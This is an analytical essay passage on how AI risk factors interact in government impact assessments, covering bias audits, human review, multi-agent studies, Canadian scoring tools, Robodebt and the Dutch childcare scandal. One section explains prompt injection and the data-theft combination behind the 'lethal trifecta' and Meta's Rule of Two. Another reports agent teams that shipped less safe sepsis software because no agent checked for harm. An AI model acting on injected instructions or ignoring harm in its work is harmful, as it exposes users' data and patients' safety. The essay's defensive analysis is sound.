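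A 2011 British study by Liu, Yang and colleagues comes closest to testing the HCR-20 designers' claim about interactions. It used the instrument's 20 items to predict violent reoffending among 1,225 male prisoners, comparing an additive logistic regression with a classification tree and a neural network. The AUCs ranged only from 0.65 to 0.72, and the neural network did slightly but not significantly better than the others. If the 20 items interact strongly, either the sample was too small to show it or the interactions involve things that item scores don't record.

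The best-known combination in this field is psychopathy with sexual deviance. In 1997 Rice and Harris reported that sex offenders with both high psychopathy scores and deviant arousal in laboratory tests committed new sexual offences much faster than the rest, while the other groups differed little from one another. This pattern resembles the pure interaction described earlier. In 2013 Hawes, Boccaccini and Murrie pooled later studies and found that offenders high on both measures had about three times the odds of sexual reoffending of other offenders.

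The pooled figure cannot by itself establish an interaction, because it compares people who have both factors with everyone else. Suppose 60% of offenders have neither factor and a 10% risk, 30% have one factor (half of them the first, half the second) and a 20% risk, and 10% have both and a 30% risk. Each factor adds 10 percentage points whether or not the other is present, so there is no interaction on the additive scale, and the combined risk is below the 40% expected on the multiplicative scale. Yet the odds for the group with both are 2.8 times those for everyone else. To establish an interaction, researchers have to report all four groups separately, as Rice and Harris did.

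### What AI assessors lack

People who favour formulas can fairly argue that judgement has been tested under favourable conditions. Clinicians usually had more information than the formula, and sometimes had feedback, but they seldom predicted more accurately. When no formula exists, Grove and Meehl recommend making one from the pooled opinions of local experts, and expect it to do at least as well as the experts judging case by case. An AI checklist with weights set by a panel is roughly this kind of formula.

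People who favour structured judgement point out that when formulas outpredicted human assessors, most of those assessors were using no structure at all. Assessors who work through a tested list do about as well as actuarial instruments, and they also explain how harm could happen and what might prevent it. For someone who has to choose safeguards, that explanation may be more useful than a slightly more accurate ranking of risk.

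Both arguments depend on conditions that AI assessors don't have. The VRAG's designers had data on 618 men in similar circumstances and predicted one broad kind of outcome. A government department may assess only a handful of systems, such as one that sorts benefit claims and another that answers questions from the public. The forensic researchers could look up new offences, even if police records miss some. In the employment insurance example, claimants might never learn that a model had wrongly closed their recalculation, so the harm would not appear in any record.

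Officials who rate AI systems also seldom find out whether their ratings were right, and by the next assessment the technology may have changed. Daniel Kahneman, a critic of expert intuition, and Gary Klein, a defender of it, agreed in 2009 that people develop reliable intuitions only when their field has stable regularities and they get enough practice with feedback to learn them. An official's confidence that two risks are dangerous together is therefore weak evidence that they are, unless the official can explain the mechanism and someone else can check it.

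Research also supports the twenty HCR-20 factors, and the evidence that structured judgement works comes only from lists of that kind. Nobody has yet shown which items on an AI checklist predict harm. Officials told to judge the answers as a whole instead of adding up points would combine them differently, but they still would not know whether they had asked the right questions.

Grove and Meehl point out that a clinic can test its predictions by having a clerk tally hits and misses until a few hundred cases have accumulated. A similar tally would be useful for AI offices. Before a system launches, they could record the point total and the assessor's own rating separately, with the reason for any difference. After launch, they could log complaints, reversed decisions and incidents for that system. A single department might need many years to reach a few hundred cases, so governments would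 have to pool their records.

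## Experiments that show AI harms depending on combinations

Researchers can test whether two AI risk factors interact by comparing a system's results with neither factor present, with each one alone and with both. These experiments don't require years of harm records. Most of them count wrong outputs or failures in a simulation, so they show how the causes of harm combine but not how many people get hurt.

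### Faces by skin type and gender

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that classify a face as a man's or a woman's, using photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from African and European countries. The table gives the percentage of faces the programs misclassified in each group, and the percentage we would expect for darker-skinned women if the separate gaps for gender and skin tone simply added together.

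| Program | Lighter men | Lighter women | Darker men | Darker women | Sum predicts | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 0.3 | 7.1 | 12.0 | 34.7 | 18.8 | +15.9 |
| Face++ | 0.8 | 6.0 | 0.7 | 34.5 | 5.9 | +28.6 |
| Microsoft | 0.0 | 1.7 | 6.0 | 20.8 | 7.7 | +13.1 |

Compared with IBM's 0.3% error rate for lighter men, the rate was 6.8 points higher for lighter women and 11.7 points higher for darker men. Adding both gaps to the 0.3% baseline gives an estimate of 18.8% for darker women. Their actual error rate was 34.7%, so the sum leaves out nearly half of it.

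IBM's error rate for darker-skinned women is higher than adding the two effects predicts, but lower than the impossible 284% predicted by multiplying the two risk ratios. Face++ has an interaction on both scales. Darker skin made no difference to its results for men, and multiplying predicts an error rate of only 5.3% for darker-skinned women.

The clearest case in *Gender Shades* is the South African subset, where Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women and no one else. This is the pure interaction described earlier, although the subset has only 91 lighter-skinned faces, too few to rule out a small error rate among them.

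Separate audits by gender and by skin type would have understated the problem. IBM's error rate was 20.3% for all women and 22.4% for all darker-skinned people. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the faces but at least 61% of each program's errors.

The interaction did not last at the three companies in the first audit. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test after the results became public. All three companies had released new versions within seven months, and their error rates for darker women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.37% and 22.50% for the same group. An extra weight based on the 2018 figures would soon have been too high for the first three companies but would still have fit Amazon fairly well.

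### Language models and combined identities

Later audits of language models often report intersectional bias, meaning that a model treats people with two marginalised identities differently from what would be expected from each identity separately. Many of these audits use too weak a test, because they flag a combination if people with both identities fare worse than people with either one alone, which can happen when the two effects simply add up.

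*LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Suppose a model rates a woman 3 points higher on anxiety than a reference person, and a Muslim person 4 points higher on depression. If the effects simply add, the model rates a Muslim woman 3 points higher on anxiety and 4 points higher on depression, a straight-line distance of 5 from the reference. This distance is greater than for either identity alone, even though the effects do not interact.

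The researchers tested how often the usual criterion misleads auditors by building 150 datasets in which identities had separate effects but never interacted. The criterion still flagged an average of 66.1 of the 738 pairs of identities in each dataset. The researchers' own test, which compares each pair with an additive prediction, flagged an average of 0.09. It was less reliable when they rounded the answers to whole numbers, as on a real questionnaire, and wrongly flagged at least one pair in 20% of those datasets.

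They then wrote descriptions of 10,000 fictional Indian people and had 13 open models fill in personality and mental-health questionnaires about each one. On the trait scores, an average of 22 pairs per model (3.0%) were detectably non-additive. The usual criterion flagged 52, and only about nine pairs were on both lists.

The strongest interactions were between gender identity and sexual orientation. For example, the models attributed less anxiety to a queer transgender person than they would have if the separate effects of the two labels had simply added up. The difference was typically 0.28 points on a scale from 0 to 21, and rewording the prompts weakened or removed it in most models. Although this is good evidence of interaction, it is poor evidence of harm because the ratings moved in a favourable direction and nobody made a decision based on them.

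The 3.0% figure also leaves out combinations that were too rare to test, including 47 pairs of caste and social class. Rahul and colleagues tested caste and class separately by changing only those two labels in otherwise identical descriptions, from Brahmin to Dalit and from rich to poor working class. They found a clear interaction in 12 of the 13 models, which an auditor relying on the main test would have missed.

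Some experiments find that effects are almost perfectly additive. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), six models role-played job seekers of different races and genders and rated their interest in adverts from 1 to 10. When the adverts used subtly exclusionary language, the average rating was 6.80 for Black women and 6.78 for Black men. The gender gap was at most 0.16 points within every racial group, so no two groups' gaps could differ by more than 0.32. Tests found no significant interaction between race and gender (p = 0.62 for inclusive adverts and 0.21 for exclusionary ones).

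The same experiment does suggest a different interaction, between race and exclusionary wording. Exclusionary wording lowered interest by 0.73 points when the job seeker had no stated identity, and the paper attributes a further drop to the race label. An auditor who crossed race only with gender would have concluded that race acts separately, because the audit did not vary the wording.

Whether effects are additive can also depend on the model. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) reports that race changed Claude's responses by 18.0 percentage points for men and 11.3 for women, an interaction of 6.7 points. GPT-4o's results were close to additive. The models also judged wealthy women more harshly than non-wealthy men. Additive effects would produce this result whenever wealth has a larger effect than sex, although the paper cites it as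 evidence against additivity.

Other audits compare subgroups without testing the difference between them. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) examines a medical language model and finds a borderline effect for Black women (t = −2.095, p = 0.050) and no significant effect for Black men (t = −0.979, p = 0.340). The paper presents this contrast as its clearest demonstration that intersectional analysis is necessary. But if the two estimates are independent and equally precise, the difference between them has a t value of only about 0.8, which chance could easily produce.

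*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), a study of résumé screening, has a similar limitation. It compares résumés for six race-gender groups with résumés that have no name. One AI tool marked down only Black men applying for a human resources job, but that result was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Another tool marked down all six groups on one underqualified résumé, which looks more like an effect of having any name.

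*Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) adds a race label to existing tests of gender bias. Claude 3.5's score for recognising such bias fell by 0.118 with the label "White" and rose by 0.170 with "Black". Both labels raised another model's score by 0.036. So the result of a gender audit can depend on whether the test mentions race. To show that race and gender interact, the researchers would also need to report how each label changed the results for men and women separately.

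### What a human reviewer is worth

Giving fixed credit for human review on a checklist makes sense only if a reviewer helps every system by about the same amount. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. According to MIT Sloan, where the researchers work, combinations did best on tasks where people outperform the AI, and on creating content. They often did worse in decision-making, which is what most impact assessments are about.

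In two of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, the AI alone was right 73% of the time.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together | Change from adding people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | −4 points |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% | +17 points |

No fixed credit for oversight suits both tasks, and knowing the AI's accuracy wouldn't help an official choose one.

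Once the reviewer's habits are known, the system's accuracy affects whether review improves the results. Suppose a reviewer corrects half of the system's mistakes and wrongly overrules 5% of its correct answers. If the system is wrong in 20% of cases, the reviewer fixes 10 errors in every 100 cases and introduces 4, a gain of 6. If it is wrong in 5% of cases, the same reviewer fixes 2.5 and introduces 4.75, so review makes the results slightly worse. The break-even point is an error rate of about 9%. A department could therefore upgrade to a better model, keep the same reviewer and the same checklist credit, and end up with review that reduces accuracy.

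The experiments come from studies published between January 2020 and June 2023, so they involve much weaker AI than departments can buy today. If people now do worse than the AI on more tasks, the hotel-review pattern should be more common. I still wouldn't drop reviewers for that reason. Average accuracy counts trivial and ruinous mistakes equally, and a claimant may need someone with the power to reverse a decision even if that person doesn't improve average accuracy. But an official who gives credit for review should ask how many errors the reviewer catches and how serious they are.

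### Three conditions that are dangerous together

Security specialists have identified a combination that matters for AI agents. Language models can mistake text in an email or on a web page for instructions from their user, a weakness called prompt injection. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns people who use such agents against combining tools that give one agent all three of the following:

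- access to private data
- exposure to content that an outsider could control
- the ability to send information out

An outsider can steal data in this way only if they can reach the agent, the agent holds something worth stealing, and the agent has a way to send it. Only one of the eight possible combinations of these conditions allows the theft, so meeting two of them adds nothing to this particular risk until the third is present.

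Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) applies a similar idea to design, recommending that an agent have at most two of the three properties in any one session until developers can reliably stop prompt injection. Its example is an assistant that reads incoming email from anyone, searches the user's inbox and sends replies. Each ability is ordinary and useful, so a checklist that scored them separately could reasonably give each a low weight.

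Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it covers changing things as well as communicating. The rule can therefore help prevent damage as well as theft, but the broader property also means that two properties can be enough to cause harm. An agent that reads untrusted content and can change records might do damage without seeing any private data. A diagram reproduced in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) labels every pair "Safe", which is too strong. The rule itself is worded more carefully, as a way to avoid only the most serious consequences.

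If an agent needs all three properties, the rule calls for supervision, such as human approval. How much human approval helps depends on whether the approver would notice a bad action.

The argument for the rule is based on how the attack works, not on measured rates of harm for the eight combinations. This is still a reasonable basis, because an official can check an agent's permissions directly and the interaction has a known mechanism. The interaction would weaken if developers learned to block prompt injection, which is why Meta presents the rule as temporary.

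### Safeguards in teams of agents

Companies increasingly use several agents together, and tests of a single agent may not predict what a team will do. Shen, Zhu and colleagues found that teams could act less safely than the individual agents in them. In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues used five Anthropic models to investigate why.

In the main task, agents wrote software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked them to catch 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. They could not meet both targets, because on the 100 test records, treating 27 of the 28 sepsis patients and nobody else would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents had to choose between safety and money, and the researchers compared one agent's choices with those of a team of one manager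 and eight programmers.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and about 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. The effect of using a team therefore depends on both the model and the task, so a fixed checklist score for "uses several agents" would be far too low in one case and too high in another.

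Srinivasan and colleagues also tested two safeguards separately and together. One was a safety lead, an agent responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any part of it. The other was a document in which the manager set out the safety requirements. The table shows how many percentage points each safeguard added to the share of sepsis cases the teams caught, compared with using neither.

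| Model | Lead alone | Document alone | Sum predicts | Both | Departure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 78.9 | 53.5 | 132.4 | 84.2 | −48.2 |
| Opus 4.7 | 23.1 | 15.8 | 38.9 | 29.0 | −9.9 |
| Opus 4.6 | 37.6 | 7.3 | 44.9 | 36.1 | −8.8 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 15.9 | 5.3 | 21.2 | 19.1 | −2.1 |
| Opus 4.1 | −0.6 | 10.5 | 9.9 | 10.9 | +1.0 |

For Mythos Preview, adding the two safeguards' separate effects predicts an improvement of 132 points on a scale that ends at 100. Either safeguard alone prevents most of the missed cases, so adding the other can prevent few more. Most of the figures come from 25 to 45 runs, and differences of 10 points or less from the additive prediction could be due to chance. In the news task, the two safeguards together raised the safety score by 8.5 points on average, close to the 6.8 that addition predicts.

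The first column shows a larger problem for a checklist. A safety lead was worth 79 points with one model and nothing with another, so a fixed credit for having one would be badly wrong even for a team with no other safeguard.

The researchers attribute the gap between teams and single agents to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent finishes its own part and no agent checks the whole. In the sepsis task, differences in whether any agent tested the finished software, noticed the harm and tried to fix it accounted for 84% of the average gap. In the news task, they accounted for only 16%, which was not statistically significant. The researchers didn't assign these behaviours at random, so the percentages describe an association.

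Adding reviewers did not reliably close the gap, whether each programmer had a separate reviewer, programmers reviewed each other, or the manager reviewed everything. Nor did it do so when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. These reviewers were AI agents, so the result may not apply to people, but it is another case in which an assessor learns little from a "yes" to "Does someone review the work?"

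### When each agent serves a different person

The agents in those teams shared a goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) instead studied agents that each worked for a different user but drew on the same resource. In one simulation, a clinic's calendar was full, and agents had to fit in urgent patients by moving routine ones. An attempt succeeded if the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

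The researchers varied whether one agent handled all the callers or each caller had their own agent, with the agents able to message each other. They also varied whether a patient's urgent symptoms and history all came up in one call or were scattered across two to five calls. The table shows failure rates in percent, converted from the reported success rates.

| Model | One agent, facts together | One agent, facts scattered | Team, facts together | Team, facts scattered | Sum predicts | Excess |
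|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 3.2 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 43.1 | 11.4 | +31.7 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 10.1 | 29.8 | 10.4 | 55.1 | 30.1 | +25.0 |
| Sonnet 5 | 11.3 | 40.4 | 14.8 | 55.2 | 43.9 | +11.3 |
| Opus 5 | 16.7 | 15.4 | 28.9 | 29.8 | 27.6 | +2.2 |
| Qwen3.8-max | 7.9 | 23.7 | 17.5 | 32.1 | 33.3 | −1.2 |

Scattering the facts and using a team each added about 4 points to GPT-5.6-sol's failure rate, but doing both added 40. An official who tested the two changes separately would have approved both. Multiplying the risk ratios predicts a failure rate of only about 17%, so the interaction is present on both the additive and multiplicative scales. For Sonnet 5, multiplying predicts 52.9%, close to the actual 55.2%, so the interaction largely disappears on the multiplicative scale. The effects are nearly additive for Opus 5 and Qwen3.8-max.

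The scenarios favoured single agents to some extent, because the researchers had screened them to ensure that a single Sonnet 5 agent could usually succeed. This helps to isolate coordination problems, but we can learn little from the failure rates about ordinary clinics. The screening doesn't obviously explain why GPT-5.6-sol coped with each difficulty alone but not with both together.

Opus 5's teams failed to get some patients with scattered facts an appointment in time. In 80% of these cases, some agent had all the relevant facts by the end, so missing information wasn't always the cause. Stricter booking instructions raised the teams' success rate across all the scenarios from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. The single agent didn't receive those instructions, so this doesn't show that teams are better when both have the same guidance.

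Letting agents message each other improved results in one simulation and worsened them in another. When agents shared a limited computing budget, teams of Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible result with messages and 7% without. In a simulated clinic, where agents could also read shared patient notes, Opus 5 teams succeeded 69.5% of the time with messages and 81.0% without. A checklist that gave communication a fixed score as a safeguard would therefore be wrong in at least one of these settings.

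The effect of adding a team lead was similarly unpredictable. In the computing task, every version of a lead that Paliskara and colleagues tried improved the teams' results. In a second task, agents placed a joint food order or travel booking. With Opus 5, 47.4% of previously failed attempts succeeded when only a lead could confirm the order or booking, compared with 45.5% when the attempts were simply run again. Blocking the confirmation until the agent had read its messages raised the success rate to 73.1%. The two tasks fail for different reasons, and a safeguard has to address the cause of failure in the task where it is used.

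Agents can also cause a collective problem without working together. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), drivers in a simulation received the same warning before choosing a route. Of 240 human participants, 129 had an average journey of less than 60 minutes, and no agent did. The agents in the main test reacted to the warning the same way and kept avoiding the quicker road. The paper attributes this to similar agents acting on shared information, although the experiment did not separate the effect of similarity from other differences between agents and people. An official who tested one agent would see a sensible response to a warning. The delays appear only when many similar agents respond together, and an assessment of one system at a time has no item for how many others will respond the same way.

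## What completed assessments and known failures show

By late 2023, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) had published seven assessments made with the federal scoring tool, more than any other department, and all seven came out at Level II. IRCC's *CIMM* (2023), a reply to a member of Parliament, lists them. One of the systems sorts visitor visa applications, another helps process privately sponsored refugees, and a third reviewed emergency travel applications from Ukrainians. Four of the seven used AI.

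These systems may really carry similar risks, but adding up many answers also tends to produce middling totals. Suppose a form has 60 yes/no questions worth one point each, each asking about a different risk, and each risk is present in 40% of systems, independently of the others. About 94% of systems would then score between 26% and 50%, the Canadian range for Level II, and all the systems in a group of seven would fall in that range about two times in three. A system would reach the top levels only if it had many problems at once, so two or three that make each other worse would not be enough.

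Seven assessments from one department are a small sample, and the employment insurance system described earlier was rated Level I. IRCC had published 26 assessments by mid-2025, according to km4s.ca's summary of a thesis by Will Tao.

### What the register leaves out

In November 2025 the Canadian government published its first register of AI systems, with 409 entries from 42 organisations. For *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) read every entry to see what it disclosed about the system's data and uncertainty, the procedures and training around the system, and the discretion left to staff.

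About 86% of the systems are for government employees rather than the public. Most entries describe what the software can do and how much time it should save. They rarely mention how staff learn to interpret the results or recognise mistakes, and many don't mention that the software can be wrong. Nearly a quarter don't specify what data the system uses.

Those omissions make it hard to assess how risk factors combine. An error in a risk flag does more damage if the officer who sees it has no training and no time to check. The border agency's Fuzzy Search tool, for example, flags high-risk travellers and goods and draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register. Das and colleagues found almost nothing in its entry about how officers review the flags. An outsider can learn that the tool produces risk flags but has no way to find out whether officers have the training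 and time to check them.

Few of the entries mention a completed impact assessment. Das and colleagues also cite a separate count in which only 4% of 303 automated government tools, or about 12, had a public assessment. Many of the 303 may never have needed one, because the federal directive covers only systems that make or support administrative decisions about people. Still, systems with published assessments are a small and unrepresentative share of those in use.

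Chinook, a well-known tool that IRCC has used since 2018, doesn't appear in the register under its own name. It condenses visa files into short summaries so that officers can decide faster. IRCC says Chinook is a Microsoft Excel tool, not AI, and makes no decisions. An application could still pass through an automated sorting system and then reach an officer who reads it mainly in Chinook. If the sorting makes a file look routine or difficult, a short summary gives the officer less chance to notice a mistake. Nobody has measured whether this happens, and an assessment that covers one system at a time would miss it under any scoring rule.

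### Sorting visa applications

The visa system in the list of seven began as a pilot in 2018, when IRCC started using computer analytics to sort online visitor visa applications from China, according to its *Privacy Impact Assessment Summary*. In January 2022, IRCC (2022) announced that it would use the method for all visitor visa applications from outside Canada. The software sorts applications by complexity and can approve the eligibility of routine ones. It can't refuse anyone or recommend a refusal, and an officer makes every final decision.

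Outside review was supposed to be one of the protections at Level II. The Government of Canada's page for the assessment includes a 2018 review by the National Research Council, but the assessment dates from 2022, so the reviewers could not have checked the answers that produced the Level II rating. According to the page, the review does not cover everything in the directive, which came into effect in 2019.

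Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, compared the assessment and the review with what applicants wrote online. They collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums about immigration to Canada and used software to group them by topic. Three of the 42 topics, with about 5% of the posts, were specifically about visitor visas, and the researchers read those posts closely.

IRCC had answered that the system would have "little to no impact" on people's rights and freedoms. The applicants mostly wrote about waiting and not knowing why things happened. One said the official processing time had risen from around 210 days to over 390. Another wanted her parents with her when her baby was born, and was afraid that a second refusal would hurt their chances later. Someone else said an officer had refused a friend a transit visa for a four-hour stop, partly for lack of money, although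 he had reported C$1,500 for it. Applicants compared bank balances, passports and travel histories to work out what officers wanted.

The posts identify a kind of harm, but they can't show how common it is or whether the software causes it. People with a smooth application have less reason to post. A long wait might come from a staff shortage or a surge in applications, and the software may have shortened it. Applicants often can't tell whether automated sorting affected their case, according to New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*.

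### How a similar assessment adds up

IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for two related tools shows how many points such answers receive. The tools sort work permit applications from people already in Canada, and they too can approve eligibility but not refuse it. The table adds up the points from that assessment.

| Area | Points | Where they came from |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 9 | Very high stakes (4); public scrutiny or frequent litigation (3); slow service without the tools (2) |
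| Algorithm | 0 | Neither a trade secret nor difficult to explain |
| Decision | 1 | Immigration services, under "other" |
| Impact | 20 | Judgement or discretion (4); users outside the team that built it (4); five effects, all "little to no impact" (5); four other answers (7) |
| Data | 22 | Personal information (4); several sources (4); links to other IT systems (4); security class (3); seven points from smaller items |
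| Total | 52 | Level II |

If the maximum was 126 points, as in the employment insurance assessment, the total is 41.3%.

IRCC answered that the stakes of the decisions were very high, but that the effects on rights, dignity, health and income would all be little to none. Its explanations make sense of both answers, since it rated the stakes of getting or losing a work permit but the effects of software that can only make positive decisions. However, the questions about effects concern "the impacts that the decision will have", and an assessor could reasonably take that to mean the decision on the permit.

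The choice of reading could have changed the level. IRCC could have answered for the permit decision and picked the most severe option for all four effects on people. If each of those answers is worth 4 points instead of 1, the total would have risen by 12 points, to 64, or 50.8%, right at the boundary with Level III. Less extreme answers would have left the score in Level II.

Secrecy raises a similar problem. IRCC answered, presumably correctly, that the algorithm was not a trade secret, but added in its written explanation that it may not disclose the rules to the public, to protect the immigration system. The assessment added no points for this secrecy, although an applicant who wants to know why a file went to the slow queue is no better off when a government withholds the rules than when a company does.

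This part of the assessment has about 20 written answers, and none of them is scored. A reader can learn a good deal from them, but the level depends only on the boxes that officials ticked.

### Missing questions or the wrong arithmetic?

Most of the gap between the visa assessment and the applicants' accounts comes from the questions and how officials answered them, not from adding up the points. In the work permit assessment, for example, officials described delay as a problem that the tools would solve, since clients were unhappy with it and IRCC expected faster decisions. They did not have to estimate how much longer difficult cases might wait while routine ones went ahead. Without that estimate, no scoring rule could account for the longer wait, whether it added the points, multiplied them or took the worst rating.

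Whether a system is opaque depends partly on who needs to understand it. The visa software uses decision trees, which the National Research Council's reviewers praised as transparent. IRCC kept them partly for that reason when the reviewers suggested trying more complex models. Das and colleagues point out that this transparency helps the officials and auditors who can see the trees, but not applicants, who can't.

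Delay and secrecy may also interact, doing more harm together than the sum of their separate harms. A long wait is easier to bear, and sometimes to shorten, for someone who knows which document is causing it. Someone who doesn't know may reapply with the same fault or give up a job offer for nothing. This interaction is plausible, but the Reddit posts can't be used to test it because hardly any come from people who waited a long time and knew exactly why. Officials would also need a question about waiting before they could give the combination any points.

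### People who fill in the forms

In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, Johnson and Heidari (2023) observed newcomers trying to complete an impact assessment. They divided 38 students from a university course on AI and society into teams of three or four. Each student played a machine learning scientist, a product manager or a user representative. Each team assessed an imaginary video chatbot with one of three forms: the Canadian tool, a similar one from the US government's council of chief information officers, or Microsoft's template. Half the teams assessed a general-purpose chatbot, and the other half assessed one for screening job applicants.

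Only the Canadian form gives a score, and many of the students who used it didn't understand how it worked or found the numbers hard to interpret. One wrote that the team was "confused about how points corresponded to our answers". The same student wanted to revisit a finished draft to see which other choices would give a lower score. That would help a team improve its design, but it would also help a team lower its score by changing only its answers.

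The students' experience suggests that publishing the weights isn't enough to make point scores as easy to follow as they're supposed to be. Someone who doesn't know why an answer adds 4 points is unlikely to notice that the total has missed something, such as two answers that are much worse together.

The content of the forms made a difference too. Five students who used Microsoft's template, which specifically mentions stereotyping, named it as a top concern afterwards, and no one else did. Several who used the American form, which specifically mentions children, worried about them. Half of all the students changed their minds about which value was most urgent for their product. People seem to look for the harms that a form lists, so they may pay less attention to an unlisted combination of risks than to the dozens of single risks on the form.

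The participants were students, not officials, and they spent one 80-minute class assessing a product that didn't exist. These conditions explain some of their complaints, such as not having enough information about the system. But real departments often complete these forms early in a project, when they don't know much about the system either. Johnson and Heidari ran no significance tests and offer the numbers only as suggestive.

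### Would another team give the same answers?

A student who used Microsoft's template complained that its ratings for safety and reliability "could vary a lot depending on who fills out the AIIA and when". It would be easy to measure this variation by having several teams assess the same system separately, as doctors and nurses did with the same patients for the blood clot score. No published study seems to have done this with the Canadian tool and a real system. The classroom study had only about two teams for each pairing of form and product, and it compared opinions rather than totals.

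Two sources suggest that agreement would be imperfect, though neither measured disagreement. After trying out its own assessment of algorithms and fundamental rights, the Government of the Netherlands (2024) called for consistent use of terms such as "fundamental rights" and "human rights". Ashar, Ginena and colleagues carried out 107 assessments with staff at a large online company, and in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale* they describe a lack of standardisation across the industry.

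Canada's outside reviews come closest to a second opinion. For example, in *Peer review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model*, data scientists at Global Affairs Canada set out to validate IRCC's assessment of another work permit system. But reviewers who start from the first team's answers may accept an interpretation they would not have chosen themselves. The Dutch pilots suggest a better test. Dutch municipalities sometimes use the same algorithm, so officials could compare assessments that each municipality wrote independently.

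Unreliable answers can do more damage to an assessment than a missing interaction, and they also weaken the obvious remedy, a rule that flags dangerous combinations. Suppose a register holds 1,000 systems, and factors A and B are each present in 10% of them, independently. Only the combination is dangerous, and ten systems have it. An office adds a rule that flags any system whose form reports both factors.

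| Share of answers that are correct | Systems flagged | Flagged systems that have both | Dangerous systems missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68 | 6 | 4 |
| 99% | 12 | 10 | 0 |

The figures are rounded averages. With the less reliable answers, more than nine in ten alarms are false and four of the ten dangerous systems go undetected. The rule is exactly right in both rows, so checking the answers should come before changing the formula, as in the earlier example with unreliable answers.

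One advantage of addition is that random mistakes partly cancel out. If 12 answers are each a point too high or too low by chance, the total is typically off by about 3.5 points, but it is off by 12 if one misunderstanding pushes them all in the same direction. IRCC's reading of "the decision" had this second kind of effect, because it kept all four answers about people low. It is debatable whether that reading was a misunderstanding, but a second team with the other reading would have produced a noticeably higher score from the same facts.

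This argument concerns impressions and predictions more than facts. Two officials who look up whether an AI agent is allowed to send email will nearly always agree, so a trigger rule can work as designed for factors like that.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is probably the best documented failure of an automated benefits system, and it involved no AI. Between 2015 and 2019, the government compared the earnings that people on benefits had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. When the two didn't match and the person hadn't explained the difference, officials spread the annual income evenly over the year and claimed back any apparent overpayment.

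Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half. The tax record shows A$26,000 for the year. Averaging that over 26 fortnights makes it look as if the person earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits, when they actually earned nothing in those fortnights.

A royal commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, reported on the scheme in July 2023. Several conditions had to coincide before a person ended up with a false debt:

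- The person's earnings were uneven. For someone with the same pay all year, averaging gives the right answer.
- The person could not disprove the debt, often because it meant finding payslips from years earlier, or because the letter went to an old address.
- No official checked with the employer first, as staff had commonly done before the scheme.

Removing any one of these usually makes the debt disappear, so for a single claimant this looks like the pure interaction described in the first section. The government had used averaging before, on a much smaller scale and with more checking by staff, and it did far less harm.

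Other conditions explain why it lasted so long. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging in this way was inconsistent with the law. From 2017, members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals ruled against the practice in individual cases, but the department did not appeal or stop. By the time the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

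The legal problem complicates any use of Robodebt as evidence for interactions. A debt calculated by averaging alone had no legal basis, however good the letters were and however many staff answered the phones. An assessor needed only to ask whether the method was lawful, and to stop if it wasn't, without considering how it combined with other factors. Canadian departments must say whether a project needs new policy authority, but their answer is added to the total score with the other answers. A trigger rule would suit this item better than points, and it could depend on this answer alone.

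Robodebt also grew from a manual pilot into an online system that replaced much of the staff's work, so an assessment of the pilot would have described a different scheme. In Canada, departments have to review their assessments when a system's functions or scope change, but according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, the impact level changes only if they complete a new assessment with updated information.

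### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents to repay childcare benefits, often accusing them of fraud they had not committed. A parliamentary committee reported in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later. A self-learning model played a part in this case by giving applications a risk score, and staff reviewed those with the highest scores. The model used whether the applicant had Dutch nationality as an indicator, and the Dutch data protection authority later found this use unlawful and discriminatory.

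The model only chose whom to look at. What happened next depended on other things:

- Under the tax authority's reading of the law, a parent who could not prove a small part of the costs had to repay the whole year's benefit. A gap of a few hundred euros could become a debt of tens of thousands.
- Officials sometimes treated every parent at a suspect childcare agency as a suspect.
- If they decided that a parent had acted with intent or gross negligence, the parent lost the right to an affordable payment plan.
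- Parents often couldn't find out what they had done wrong, and until October 2019 the highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing rule.

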